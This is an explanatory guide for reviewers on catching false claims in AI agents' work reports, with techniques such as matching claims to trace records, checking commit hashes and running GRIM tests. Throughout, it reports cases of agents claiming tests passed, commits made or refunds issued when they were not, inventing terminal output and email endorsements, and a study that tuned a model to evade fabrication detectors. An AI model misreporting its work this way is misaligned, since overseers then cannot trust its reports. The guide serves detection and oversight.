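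False reports can be precise. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent reported refunding $686 to a customer's card, but the database had no record of the refund. The amount makes the claim easier to check, but it isn't evidence that the customer received the money.

Another of Advani's experiments shows how easily a model can add such detail. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures in the style of a confident service agent, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. One original message said that the refund needed manual approval and that the agent would transfer the customer to a human, but the rewritten version falsely said that the refund had gone through and would arrive "within 3–5 business days". All 50 rewritten messages claimed a success that had not happened, yet the detector changed its verdict to false success in only 10 runs. Advani also found that language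 models acting as judges tend to treat confident wording as a sign of completion.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why models give exact answers when they don't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

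Their explanation is that most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the date correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average, and admitting that it doesn't know earns zero. "Sometime in autumn" would be true, but it earns nothing if the test accepts only the exact date. Optimising a model for such tests therefore encourages it to guess, and to guess precisely. This argument concerns questions with short answers, so it doesn't show that models do the same in reports on long tasks.

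Models also invent precise technical details. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested code-writing models with requests that they could not properly fulfil. Some involved plausible but nonexistent packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The models fabricated an answer to 94% of these prompts, compared with 14% when the prompt misspelled the name of a real package. About two thirds of all fabrications in the study came with no caveat. Reviewers therefore still have to look up a package name in a report, even though it looks like solid evidence.

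Expressions of doubt are slightly more informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version that left out its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. When given the incomplete versions, the models asked for the missing information about a third of the time and otherwise answered.

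Of the wrong answers to both versions, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, but hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.56). Sadi and colleagues tested answers to questions, not agents' reports. If the pattern holds for reports, a phrase such as "should work" is a good reason to look more closely, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the work succeeded.

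### Checkable details in human lies

Psychologists have studied whether liars avoid details that others can check. The verifiability approach is based on this idea, and *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) explains it through a dilemma that liars face. People tend to believe detailed accounts, so a liar wants to give plenty of detail, but an investigator may check those details and expose the lie. One solution is to give many details that nobody can check. A liar might describe the weather and his mood on a walk through the park, but not name a friend he met there or mention a card payment.

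Evidence suggests that truth tellers give more checkable details than liars, though the effect is modest. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 results from 1,532 participants and found an effect size of g = 0.42, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart. The number of uncheckable details did not distinguish the groups. A second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), combined 28 results and found a similar effect of 0.49, which was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible.

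In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) explain that an effect size of 0.5 means a randomly chosen truth teller has about a 64% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen liar (an AUROC of 0.64). They also repeated an earlier experiment in which some participants stole an exam and then claimed to have spent the time on ordinary activities around campus. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details, compared with 3.8 for liars. The effect size was 0.50, less than half the 1.14 in the original experiment.

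It is also unclear how much checkability adds to a simple count of details. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* argues that the quality of details matters more than their number. But when Verschuere and colleagues counted all details, checkable or not, the effect was larger, at 0.80. It was also larger in the data from the experiment they repeated.

These results transfer only partly to language models, because the theory depends on how hard and risky it is for a liar to add details. Someone who invents a witness has to remember the story and risks having someone try to call that witness. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which the liars had to lie only about why they had carried out a task. They could truthfully describe what they had done, but they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers, so they must have been holding back. A model can add a false amount, file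 path or running time in a few more words. Apart from the low rate of false successes in Advani's telecoms tasks, there is little evidence that the prospect of a check makes it hold back. A reviewer therefore shouldn't count checkable details as a sign that an agent's report is honest.

The method's request for checkable details is still useful. Vrij and colleagues report that when interviewers tell people in advance that they will look for such details, the difference between truth tellers and liars rises to 0.80, because truth tellers add more of them. A model, however, may answer the same request with an invented detail, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday, so the request helps the reviewer only if they check the answer. If an agent names a command, a file and a number of passed tests, the reviewer can compare all three with the trace, which they can't do if the agent only says "All good".

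A reviewer cannot yet check a vague claim, but it may still be true. If the decision to accept the work depends on a vague sentence, the reviewer should first find out what it refers to by reading the diff or the trace, or by asking the agent to restate it. The reviewer should then check the restated claim, since a precise claim can also be false. Reviewers who object only to claims they can prove wrong will be most likely to accept the vaguest reports. Yang and colleagues see a similar problem in training, where rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

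## Reported results with no command or output behind them

When an agent runs a test, saves a file or sends a message, the trace should contain the tool call and the tool's reply. A reviewer can therefore check a precise claim by looking for the matching call and reply. If they are missing, the agent may have invented the result, although there are also innocent explanations.

### Matching claims to records

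The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. For each claim, write down the record that the work should have left, meaning the tool call and its output.
3. Look for that record in the trace. Only the tool's output counts, not the model's description of it.
4. Confirm that the record came after the last change that could have affected the result.

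It helps to finish the second step, deciding what to look for, before opening the trace. A long trace contains many successful calls, and a reviewer can otherwise easily mistake one of them for evidence.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example sends the agent back to finish the date parser. The second report reads: "Installed pytest, updated the remaining four callers, all 212 tests pass, changes committed." (A commit is a saved version of the project. Git, the program that stores these versions, identifies each one by a string of letters and digits called a hash.) The trace continues:

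| Step | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Install `pytest` | Installation succeeded |
| 13–15 | Edit the code at three of the four remaining matches | File saved, three times |
| 16 | Run the tests with `pytest` | `212 passed` |
| 17 | Edit the code at the last match | File saved |
| 18 | Run `git commit` | New commit, with its hash |

Every claim has a record this time, but the agent ran the tests at step 16 and edited the last caller at step 17, so no test has run on the committed code. The last edit may well be fine, and the developer can check by rerunning the tests.

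Correcting a typo in the documentation after a test has run won't normally affect the result, but a new library version, a changed setting or different test data can. If it is unclear whether a change matters, rerunning the test is usually quicker than working it out.

The following table lists the records that should exist for common claims. The last column gives a check that doesn't rely on the agent or its trace.

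| Claim | Expected record in the trace | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| File written | A write or edit call for that path, and the tool's confirmation | Open the file on disk and look at its contents and the time of its last change |
| Tests passed | The test command, the number of tests run and the result, all after the last relevant change | Run the same command and confirm that it runs more than zero tests |
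| Commit made | A `git commit` call whose output includes a hash | Run `git log -1 --stat` on the right branch and look for the same hash and the expected files |
| Message sent | A call to the mail or chat service with the recipient and text, and the service's reply | Find the message in the recipient's inbox or the service's delivery log |
| Service deployed | The deployment call, its final status and the version it deployed | Look up which version is running and compare it with the intended commit |
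| Number computed | The data that the agent read, the calculation and an output containing the number | Confirm that the data is complete, then repeat the calculation |

Explyt, a company that sells a coding agent, recommends similar checks for files, tests and commits, and says that none takes more than a minute. It also suggests `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes. An empty list is weak evidence of a commit, because the list is also empty if the agent never changed a file. The reviewer should print the current directory and branch first, since it's easy to run a command in the wrong copy of a project.

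### Claims with no tool call

Sometimes the model writes out a command that never runs. To use a tool, the model has to produce a request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Reliability* describes a common fault in which the model's text looks like a tool call but lacks the structured field that marks it as one, so the software treats it as ordinary text and runs no tool. The system's status page and logs can still look healthy.

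The model may then carry on as if it had received a result. Explyt describes a bug report from May 2026 in which Claude Code printed its commands as plain text. The commands included commits, checks, uploads and a pull request merge, and the session log contained no tool result for any of them. In another April 2026 report, OpenAI's Codex said it had committed a change and opened a pull request with a tool called `make_pr`. The user couldn't find the commit hashes in any branch or local copy, and the documented tools for that version of Codex didn't include `make_pr`. Both reports come from individual users or teams, so they show that the fault occurs but not how often.

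A reviewer can find this fault by searching the trace for the command. If it appears only in the model's messages, with no tool output after it, the command didn't run. If the agent reports a commit, the reviewer can run `git fetch` to update the local copy, then `git cat-file -e` followed by the hash, which returns an error if the local copy has no such object.

### Calls that failed or never finished

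An agent can also run the right command, get an error and report a result anyway. Wu Long's *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code* describes a bug report from a user of OpenClaw, an AI agent. The user had asked for a Python script that reads a CSV file and outputs basic statistics. The command line returned only `python: command not found`. The agent then gave column names and row counts and said the script was saved and ready to use, but no script existed on disk.

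BenediktSchackenberg (2026) explained that the error occurred because the agent's isolated environment had a program called `python3` but none called `python`, and proposed a fix that made both names work. The fix removed the trigger, but BenediktSchackenberg noted that the agent's tendency to invent results after a failed call was a separate problem.

This is one user's report, but it shows that a reviewer may need to read only a little of the trace. An error about a missing program can't be the source of a row count. The request hadn't named a CSV file either, so the agent had no table to describe. A visible error doesn't guarantee an honest report, although most agents in the broken-tool experiment didn't invent a result after an error like this one.

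Cancelled calls are easier to overlook. Claude Code can make several tool calls at once, and if one fails, the software may cancel the others and return empty results for them. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports in which the model filled these gaps with the output it expected. In one, it also made up an instruction from the user. The page's author sells a handbook on false success claims, and the page does not test its explanation of the behaviour, but its advice is sound. If any call in a group was cancelled, the reviewer should treat the whole group's reported results as unconfirmed and rerun the important commands one at a time.

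### Output written by the model

A report may include what looks like text copied from a terminal, with a command, a list of tests and a tick beside each. The model can write this, like the rest of the report, without running anything.

*Antigravity bug* (2026), posted in May by a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes such a case. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, proposed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had built and verified the feature, and included terminal output in which three named tests passed.

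The two new files were supposed to be those tests and the script that ran them. The user searched the whole disk and found neither file. The project's commit history contained no file with either name, and git's log of recent activity showed no sign that anyone had committed the work and then undone it. The only files changed in the past hour were unrelated background logs.

The post's claim that none of the seven changes reached the disk seems slightly too strong, since a later passage mentions that part of one change existed as an uncommitted edit. This doesn't affect the main finding, because tests in a missing file can't have passed.

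The reason for the invented output is less certain. When the user presented the evidence, the agent wrote that its edits had been waiting for approval when it ran the tests, and that it had made up the expected output. That may be true, but the explanation comes from the same agent that wrote the false report. The post is a single user's account and reproduces the write-up but not the raw result of the test command, so a reader can't tell whether the command never ran or whether it returned an error that the agent ignored.

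To check pasted output, a reviewer can pick a distinctive line, such as the name of a test or a running time, and search the raw tool results for it. If the line appears only in the model's messages, the model wrote it. Finding the line in a tool result is better evidence that the output is genuine, but the reviewer should also read the command that produced it, because a command like `echo "212 passed"` prints that line without running any tests.

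### Checks on an earlier version

A check can be real but apply to a version that the agent has since replaced. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The trace did contain a healthy status, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the system had not yet begun to build the new one.

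In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they had coding agents build or improve other agents. They compared 61 final reports with the record of each agent's work, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. The records contradicted nine of the reports.

Six of the nine cases came from tasks in which the agent had to build something from scratch. In four of those six, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

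In another run, GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file, but the delivered file was byte-for-byte identical to the one it had started with. GPT-5.5 had made the improvements in a later round of work, and the evaluation system then selected an earlier round because that round had scored higher. The trace would contain records of the edits, so a reviewer would discover the problem only by opening the delivered file.

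Reviewers should therefore note which version each check used. If the output includes a commit hash, they can compare it with the hash of the version awaiting approval. Otherwise, they have to rely on the order of the calls, as with the 212 tests.

### Calls that do not establish the claimed effect

The hardest mismatch to spot is a successful call that doesn't prove the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe a user whose program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

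The agent had made the edit, and the program did call the new code. But the routine meant to create the tables split its database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so none of the commands ran. The trace recorded that a file was saved, which would have happened whether or not the routine worked. Listing the tables in the database after a restart would have shown whether the routine had created them.

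The plugin that "should start normally" failed in a similar way. The agent tested it with a mock client and never contacted OpenCode's actual services, so the test couldn't reveal a problem connecting to them.

In both cases, it would have helped to ask whether the record would look any different if the claim were false. Asking the same question exposes a fault in a test tool that Explyt describes. An agent ran `ctest`, a test runner, with a test name that matched nothing. `ctest` ran no tests but returned exit code 0, which normally signals success, and the agent reported that all tests had passed. A reviewer who looked only at the exit code would have made the same mistake. The tool's maintainers confirmed the cause and changed the tool, so this case is better documented than most of the user reports.

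Success messages from outside services have a similar weakness. In an imagined example from tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* (2026), an agent sends a confirmation email and issues a refund. Both tools return a success message, but neither the email nor the money arrives. The messages mean only that the services accepted the requests. A reviewer who needs to know whether the customer received the refund has to check the payment itself.

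An edit can also be correct but have no effect because other code overrides it. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results every time, so it never used the new default. The diff contained the edit the agent reported, and only a search on the page would have shown that nothing had changed.

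Claims about causes need a different kind of record. Yang and colleagues describe an audio program that produced no sound. According to one assessment, a particular component might not be receiving audio, but the agent presented this in its final report as a definite explanation of the silence. A replacement for the component compiled, but that didn't show why the original was silent. To support the claim, the trace would need a test whose result depended on whether the component was at fault.

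### Traces that only read data

If a task requires a change, the trace should contain at least one call that could have made it. The AppWorld runs that ended in a false success often lacked such a call.

Advani found that the best signs of a false success in AppWorld, as opposed to an honest failure, included repeated requests for a list of payments and a request for saved payment cards. The best signs of an honest failure included two or three attempts in a row to place the same order.

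The number of calls is much less useful. On the easiest tasks, the agents averaged 23 calls before a false claim of success and 37 before an honest failure, but on the hardest tasks they averaged 51 before a false claim and 34 before an honest failure. A long trace therefore doesn't show that the agent did the work.

These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all of which date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

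The same logic applies to any model, however, because an agent that only looked at an order can't have cancelled it. The reviewer needs to know what the task required, since some tasks, such as counting someone's favourite songs, involve no changes. The reviewer also needs to check what each POST request did, because some only log the agent in.

### Reports that admit incomplete work

Wang and colleagues found that the records contradicted nine of the 40 reports (22.5%) that claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the other 21 reports, which admitted that the work had failed or was only partly complete.

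The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine had been distributed at random among all 61 reports, there would have been less than a 2% chance of none being among the 21. But zero out of 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and several of the reports came from the same model, so they weren't fully independent.

The comparison is also biased, because an agent that says it couldn't finish usually claims fewer successes, which leaves fewer statements for the records to contradict. The result gives a reviewer with little time a reason to start with reports that claim complete success. It doesn't show that the rest of a report is accurate when the agent admits one failure, so any claim in such a report that a decision depends on still needs a record.

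### Why a missing record is not proof

Some results can be inferred from a command without separate confirmation. In one report studied by Yang and colleagues, the agent said that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had created `package-lock.json`. The agent never looked for the file afterwards, but the trace showed that it hadn't existed beforehand and that the installation had succeeded in the same folder.

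The researchers' automatic detector rejected the claim for lack of confirmation. The researchers accepted it, more sensibly, because the trace contained a command that normally creates this file. A reviewer who demands a second record for every ordinary side effect will reject many true claims. If the file is important, the reviewer can check for it on disk in a few seconds.

The trace may also be incomplete. The software may have shortened a long output, or the agent may have done the work in an earlier session. Some systems divide a task among several agents, so the record may be in another agent's trace.

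Reports can also understate what an agent did. Explyt mentions a case in which Codex committed its files correctly and then reported them as uncommitted.

A claim with no record is more accurately called "unsupported" than "false". The reviewer should next run the independent check from the table. If the file exists or the tests pass, the reviewer can accept the work, although the agent may still have given a false account of how it checked the work. A failed check is much stronger grounds for rejecting the claim than a gap in the trace.

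### When no trace is available

A reviewer who receives only the final report should first ask for the session log, since the agent's software may have kept one even if nobody attached it. Without a log, the reviewer has to rely entirely on the independent checks. The Antigravity user relied mainly on the disk and the project's history, which were enough to show that the test files didn't exist.

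It's best to decide what would count as success before reading the report. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* describes a four-task browser test that worked this way. The agent's claim didn't affect the verdict, and the check identified every false claim of success as a failure.

This approach works for claims about the present state of something, such as a file, a payment or a running service. It can't show whether the agent ran a test last night, but the reviewer can run the test now. That is usually more useful, because the decision is about the current code.

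Claims to have read or inspected something are the hardest to check without a trace. If an agent reports that it checked 80 files and found no problems, the files look the same whether it opened all 80 or only 11. A reviewer can inspect a few files for obvious problems the agent missed, but this tests the agent's conclusion, not whether it read every file. If it matters that every file was read, someone has to repeat the inspection and record it.

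## File paths, counts and versions that do not match

An agent can do real work, leave a full record of it and still get a detail wrong in its report. These errors are easy to find because the reviewer rarely has to understand the code. The reviewer can check that a file path exists, redo a count, or check that a commit is part of the version running on the server.

Some comparisons cost less than others, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

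| Compare the report with | What the reviewer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | Only the report | Do the parts add up to the total? |
| The files or the live system | Access to the project or service | Does the folder hold as many files as the agent reported? |
| The trace | The session log and time to search it | Which version did the health check cover? |

If two figures in a report disagree, at least one is wrong, but the reviewer usually has to open the files to find out which. The trace takes longest to search and is mainly useful for details about the past, such as which version a test covered.

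### Counts that don't add up

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four to-do files in a project that already had six, then reported "Pending todos: 6 → 14". The total should have been ten. The user noticed the jump from the report alone and asked about it. The agent then listed the folder and found ten files, so there was no need to search the trace. It may have reached 14 by adding the four new files twice.

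A count can also be too low for the task. In *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, a developer describes asking 78 agents to find and use an API, an interface through which programs request a service, on a company website. Each agent had to list every request it made. One agent reported success but listed only one request, although the task required at least two, one to find the API's address and another to call it.

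The task had succeeded even though the log was false. The website attached a cryptographic signature to every successful response, and the developer used it to confirm that the API had done the work. Without signatures, a reviewer can reason similarly by working out the minimum number of steps the task requires before reading the agent's list. If the list is shorter, the agent has left something out or made the list up.

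Some counts are correct only under a loose definition of what the agent counted. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip, a small explanatory pop-up, in "7 locations". One of the seven was a chart button, but the agent had only imported the tooltip's code into that chart's file and never used it there. Someone who counted the changed files could have reached seven without noticing the problem. A search for the tooltip's name would have revealed the unused import.

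### Paths that are missing or beside the point

A reviewer can check a path by running `ls` on it, which returns an error if nothing is there. The invented test files in the Antigravity case failed this check. But a missing file sometimes has an ordinary explanation. The agent may have given the path relative to a different folder, saved the file on another branch or deleted a temporary file when it finished.

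A path can also exist but have little to do with the request. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one user wanted a card on a web page to show the reason for an error directly, not only in a tooltip. The agent edited a list on the Settings page and reported that the reason would now "show inline below the model ID" in the card. But separate code in `providers.js` drew the card, and the agent hadn't changed that code. The path was valid and the edit was real, so the reviewer had to check whether the edited code produced the part of the page the user meant.

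Agents also report that things don't exist when they do. When the developer in *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* moved the API to an unusual address, five of eight agents reported that the site had no such API. It was still working, one path segment away from where they had looked. A failed search shows only that the agent didn't find the API at the addresses it tried. When an agent reports that something doesn't exist, a reviewer should ask which addresses it tried, because a short list is often enough to show how little it searched.

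### Fixes that are not in the version people use

A fix can exist in one version of a project and be missing from another. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix for a project's release process and told the user it was "already on that PR" (pull request). But the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. A merge includes only the commits on the branch at that moment, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code.

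The reviewer could have discovered this by comparing the merge time on the pull request's page with the creation time of the fix. A commit created after the merge can't have been part of it.

The "deployed and healthy" report from the previous section contained a similar mistake, and comparing hashes would have exposed it:

1. Find the hash of the commit that contains the fix.
2. Find the hash named in the health result.
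3. Find the hash of the version that is now running.

All three should show the same version, or at least a version that includes the fix. Here the health result showed an older commit, so the reviewer could have stopped at the second step.

If the running version is newer than the fix, the hashes will differ even when nothing is wrong. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor`, followed by the hash of the fix and then the hash of the running version, returns exit code 0 if the fix is in that version's history and 1 if it isn't. A common exception occurs when a team merges a branch by combining all its commits into a single new one. The new commit has its own hash, so the command can return 1 even though the fix is present, and the reviewer has to look for the changed lines in the running version's code.

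Of the 339 false claims that Yang and colleagues classified, only 12 credited work or results to the wrong version and only 11 misstated a quantity. A wrong version can still do harm, because a team that believes a security fix is live may stop working on it.

### Impossible numbers

Some reported numbers can't be right whatever the data were. Suppose an agent reports that 95.5% of a project's 212 tests passed. The rate would be 95.3% if 202 passed and 95.8% if 203 did, so either the percentage or the number of tests is wrong.

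Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, apply this idea to averages in psychology papers. The name stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose an agent reports that 20 answers, each scored with a whole number from 1 to 5, had a mean score of 3.47. The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of scores: 3.47 × 20 = 69.4.
2. The scores are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. The nearest candidates are 69 and 70.
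3. Divide each by 20: 69 ÷ 20 = 3.45 and 70 ÷ 20 = 3.50.
4. Neither result is 3.47, so no set of 20 whole-number scores has this mean.

The test works best with few scores. With 20 scores, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so an arbitrary wrong mean has about an 80% chance of being impossible. With 75 scores, the chance falls to 25%, and with 100 or more it is zero. Testing several means from the same report helps, since six wrong means from samples of 75 have only about an 18% chance of all passing. For percentages given to one decimal place, the method works with samples of up to about 1,000.

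The reviewer has to know how the agent arrived at the scores. If each of the 20 answers received three whole-number scores and the agent averaged all 60, a mean of 3.47 is possible, since 208 ÷ 60 rounds to 3.47. Brown and Heathers themselves mistook an average of several questions for the result of a single question when they checked one article.

They examined 260 articles and found 71 with numbers they could test. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible value. They then requested the data behind the 21 articles with the most serious problems and received enough to check nine. All nine contained errors, mostly ordinary ones. Some authors had reported the wrong number of participants, one had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, and others had copied figures incorrectly.

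These nine cases can't show how often an impossible number is an honest mistake, because researchers who had invented their data would be unlikely to send it. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that an anomaly alone does not establish misconduct. The cause matters less to someone reviewing an agent's report, because the number is wrong either way and somebody has to find the right one before using it.

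Crone and Green also describe two related methods. GRIMMER tests whether a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are, is possible for a given mean and sample size. SPRITE builds examples of data that would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, so a person can see whether they look realistic. When researchers used SPRITE on a study of how many carrots young children ate, the results suggested that some children must have eaten at least 46.

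If the agent's data is available, repeating the calculation is quicker and more conclusive than any of these tests, which are for figures reported without data. The tests also don't help if an agent invents the data and then uses a program to calculate the average correctly.

### Data sets that a model made up

An agent may fabricate a whole table of data instead of a single figure. In the best-known early example, from 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the data covered 300 imaginary patients with keratoconus, a disease of the cornea, and made one type of corneal transplant appear better than another. A real trial with 77 patients had found similar results for both.

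Giannaccare's group wanted to show how easily a model could produce convincing evidence for a false conclusion. They gave the data to the author of a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, who found many flaws with a short program:

- No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial.
- Some patients' names didn't match their recorded sex.
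- An improbable number of patients were 17 years old.
- Some operations took place at weekends, although surgeons normally schedule this kind of surgery for weekdays.
- Some digits appeared too often in the measurements.

The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu also examined the data. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, they too found the mismatched names, as well as too many ages ending in 7 or 8, but only after a thorough examination. They were also suspicious because patients' eye tests before and after surgery were not correlated, though the blog post's author didn't expect a strong correlation. Reviewers need knowledge of the subject to judge whether two measurements should be related, but not to check a name or a date.

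Later work showed that a model can avoid many of these signs if someone tells it what they are. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o fabricate 12 data sets and ran 304 statistical tests on them. Signs of fabrication, including wrongly calculated ages and first visits at weekends, appeared in 103 of the tests (33.9%). The researchers then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for evading the tests. Its 12 data sets showed signs of fabrication in only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed as authentic.

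An agent that invents data to fill a gap normally has no such instructions, so its data may resemble the first group more than the second. But the study used a 2024 model, and newer models may avoid obvious flaws without help.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 language technology papers with invented results, then compared their results tables with those in 1,012 recent papers by people. The invented tables repeated values more often, used fewer decimal places, and tended to have columns that rose or fell steadily. Differences between neighbouring numbers also matched up less often than in real tables, where one column may give the improvement over another.

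Huang and colleagues' main measure uses a second language model to score how predictable a table is. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text. They subtract the perplexity of the headings and labels from that of the digits. A large difference means the labels look conventional but the numbers look unusual beside them, which was more common in the invented tables.

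With all its measures combined, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2. At a setting that falsely flagged about 5% of human-written papers, it caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers but 21.8% of the GPT-5.2 papers. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye reached an AUROC of 0.66, somewhat better than guessing.

In the study, models wrote all the papers with invented results and people wrote all the papers with real ones, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise how models lay out a table. The study did not test whether the detector would also flag a table written by an agent that had run a real experiment. Huang and colleagues recommend the method only for deciding which papers a person should examine.

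### Descriptions that do not match the code

With coding agents, mismatches are most common between a pull request's description and its diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 23,247 pull requests that five agents made to public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

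They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*, where *a* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, *b* whether the types of file it mentions appear in the diff, and *c* whether its wording suits the type of task. For example, a description that mentions new tests loses points if the diff contains no test files. They counted pull requests with a score below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

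By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The overall rate is far lower than the 37.2% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false claim, partly because the score is coarse. It can detect a missing test file, but not a test that checks the wrong thing. Two researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand. The score had flagged only 54.8% of those they labelled clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not clear mismatches.

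Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 pull requests with full or partial mismatches by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, was what they call phantom changes, where the description claims changes that the code does not contain. Another 18.8% had generic or unfinished text. Most of the rest described too little or left out important changes.

Project maintainers accepted far fewer of the highly inconsistent pull requests:

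| Agent | Highly inconsistent, accepted | Other pull requests, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four | 62% of 172 | 82% of 20,400 |

The overall gap is 51.7 percentage points, but it falls to about 20 without Copilot, as shown in the last row, which is calculated from the study's figures. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their advice suggests that some agents opened a pull request describing their plan and never did the work. Maintainers would reject an empty pull request even if its description were honest.

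The difference in acceptance remained statistically significant after Gong and colleagues accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. The study is observational, so it can't show that the mismatch caused the rejections. Maintainers still accepted 115 of the 406, which gives reviewers a reason for care. Some of those may have contained good code with a poor description, while others may have been accepted because a reviewer trusted the description.

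Reviewers can do the easiest part of this comparison by eye, listing the files and features that the description mentions and looking for each one in the diff's list of changed files. This takes a minute or two for a small change and should reveal most phantom changes that would have needed their own file.

### Invented details in emails

Agents that write to people invent details too. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, where several agents with their own computers and a shared chat work towards open-ended goals. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

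Some of the emails promoted a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and turned the tool down both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that a senior director had tested the tool, and then that the charity was using it around the world.

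A reviewer could have disproved all of this by opening the charity's two replies. The agents' own notes would have been less help, because Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation in its memory. Its emails repeated only the supposed validation.

In emails about a puzzle game, the agents made up testimonials from teachers and figures for the number of players. Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced some of these figures without a source, and the only comment on them in its written reasoning was that such numbers would "demonstrate relevance". Reviewers should therefore ask where a figure comes from when it appears exactly where a persuasive email would need it.

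Another model, OpenAI's o3, often invented placeholder details, such as a name and password for a Twitter account it had failed to create, when it couldn't find the real ones. Tekofsky suspects that it forgot they were placeholders after the software condensed its memory. The same model reported without checking that a public vote had gone in its favour, but another agent counted the votes and found nine of 13 against it.

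The account is a collection of examples from 2025 models, so it gives no reliable error rate for current agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception because Tekofsky found that all seven emails it sent were truthful.

### Harmless mismatches and consistent fabrications

A wrong detail doesn't always mean the work is bad. The agent that reported 14 to-do items had created all four new files correctly. Only the total needed correcting, both in the report and in any later record that repeated it. Yang and colleagues mention another report that had a wrong count but a usable comparison of two folders. The GRIM preprint contains a similar slip. To illustrate a point about rounding, it gives 297 ÷ 88 as exactly 3.125. The correct answer is 3.375, but the point still holds because 275 ÷ 88 is 3.125.

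How seriously a reviewer should take a mismatch depends on what the report will be used for. A wrong total is a nuisance to a developer who only wants the new to-do files, but it matters if a manager plans next month's work from it. A wrong commit hash in a deployment report nearly always matters, because it means nobody has yet checked the version customers are using.

Matching details are weaker evidence than conflicting ones. An agent that invents a test run can easily make the passes and failures add up to the total, and an agent that received only half a table can report a sum that matches that half. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* makes a similar point about clinical trials, where invented patient data can be plausible enough to trigger no automatic warning. Checking a report's details against each other can therefore expose an error,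 but to confirm a result the reviewer needs something the agent didn't write, such as the original data, the recipient's reply or the version number on the live server.

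## Changes and failures left out of the report

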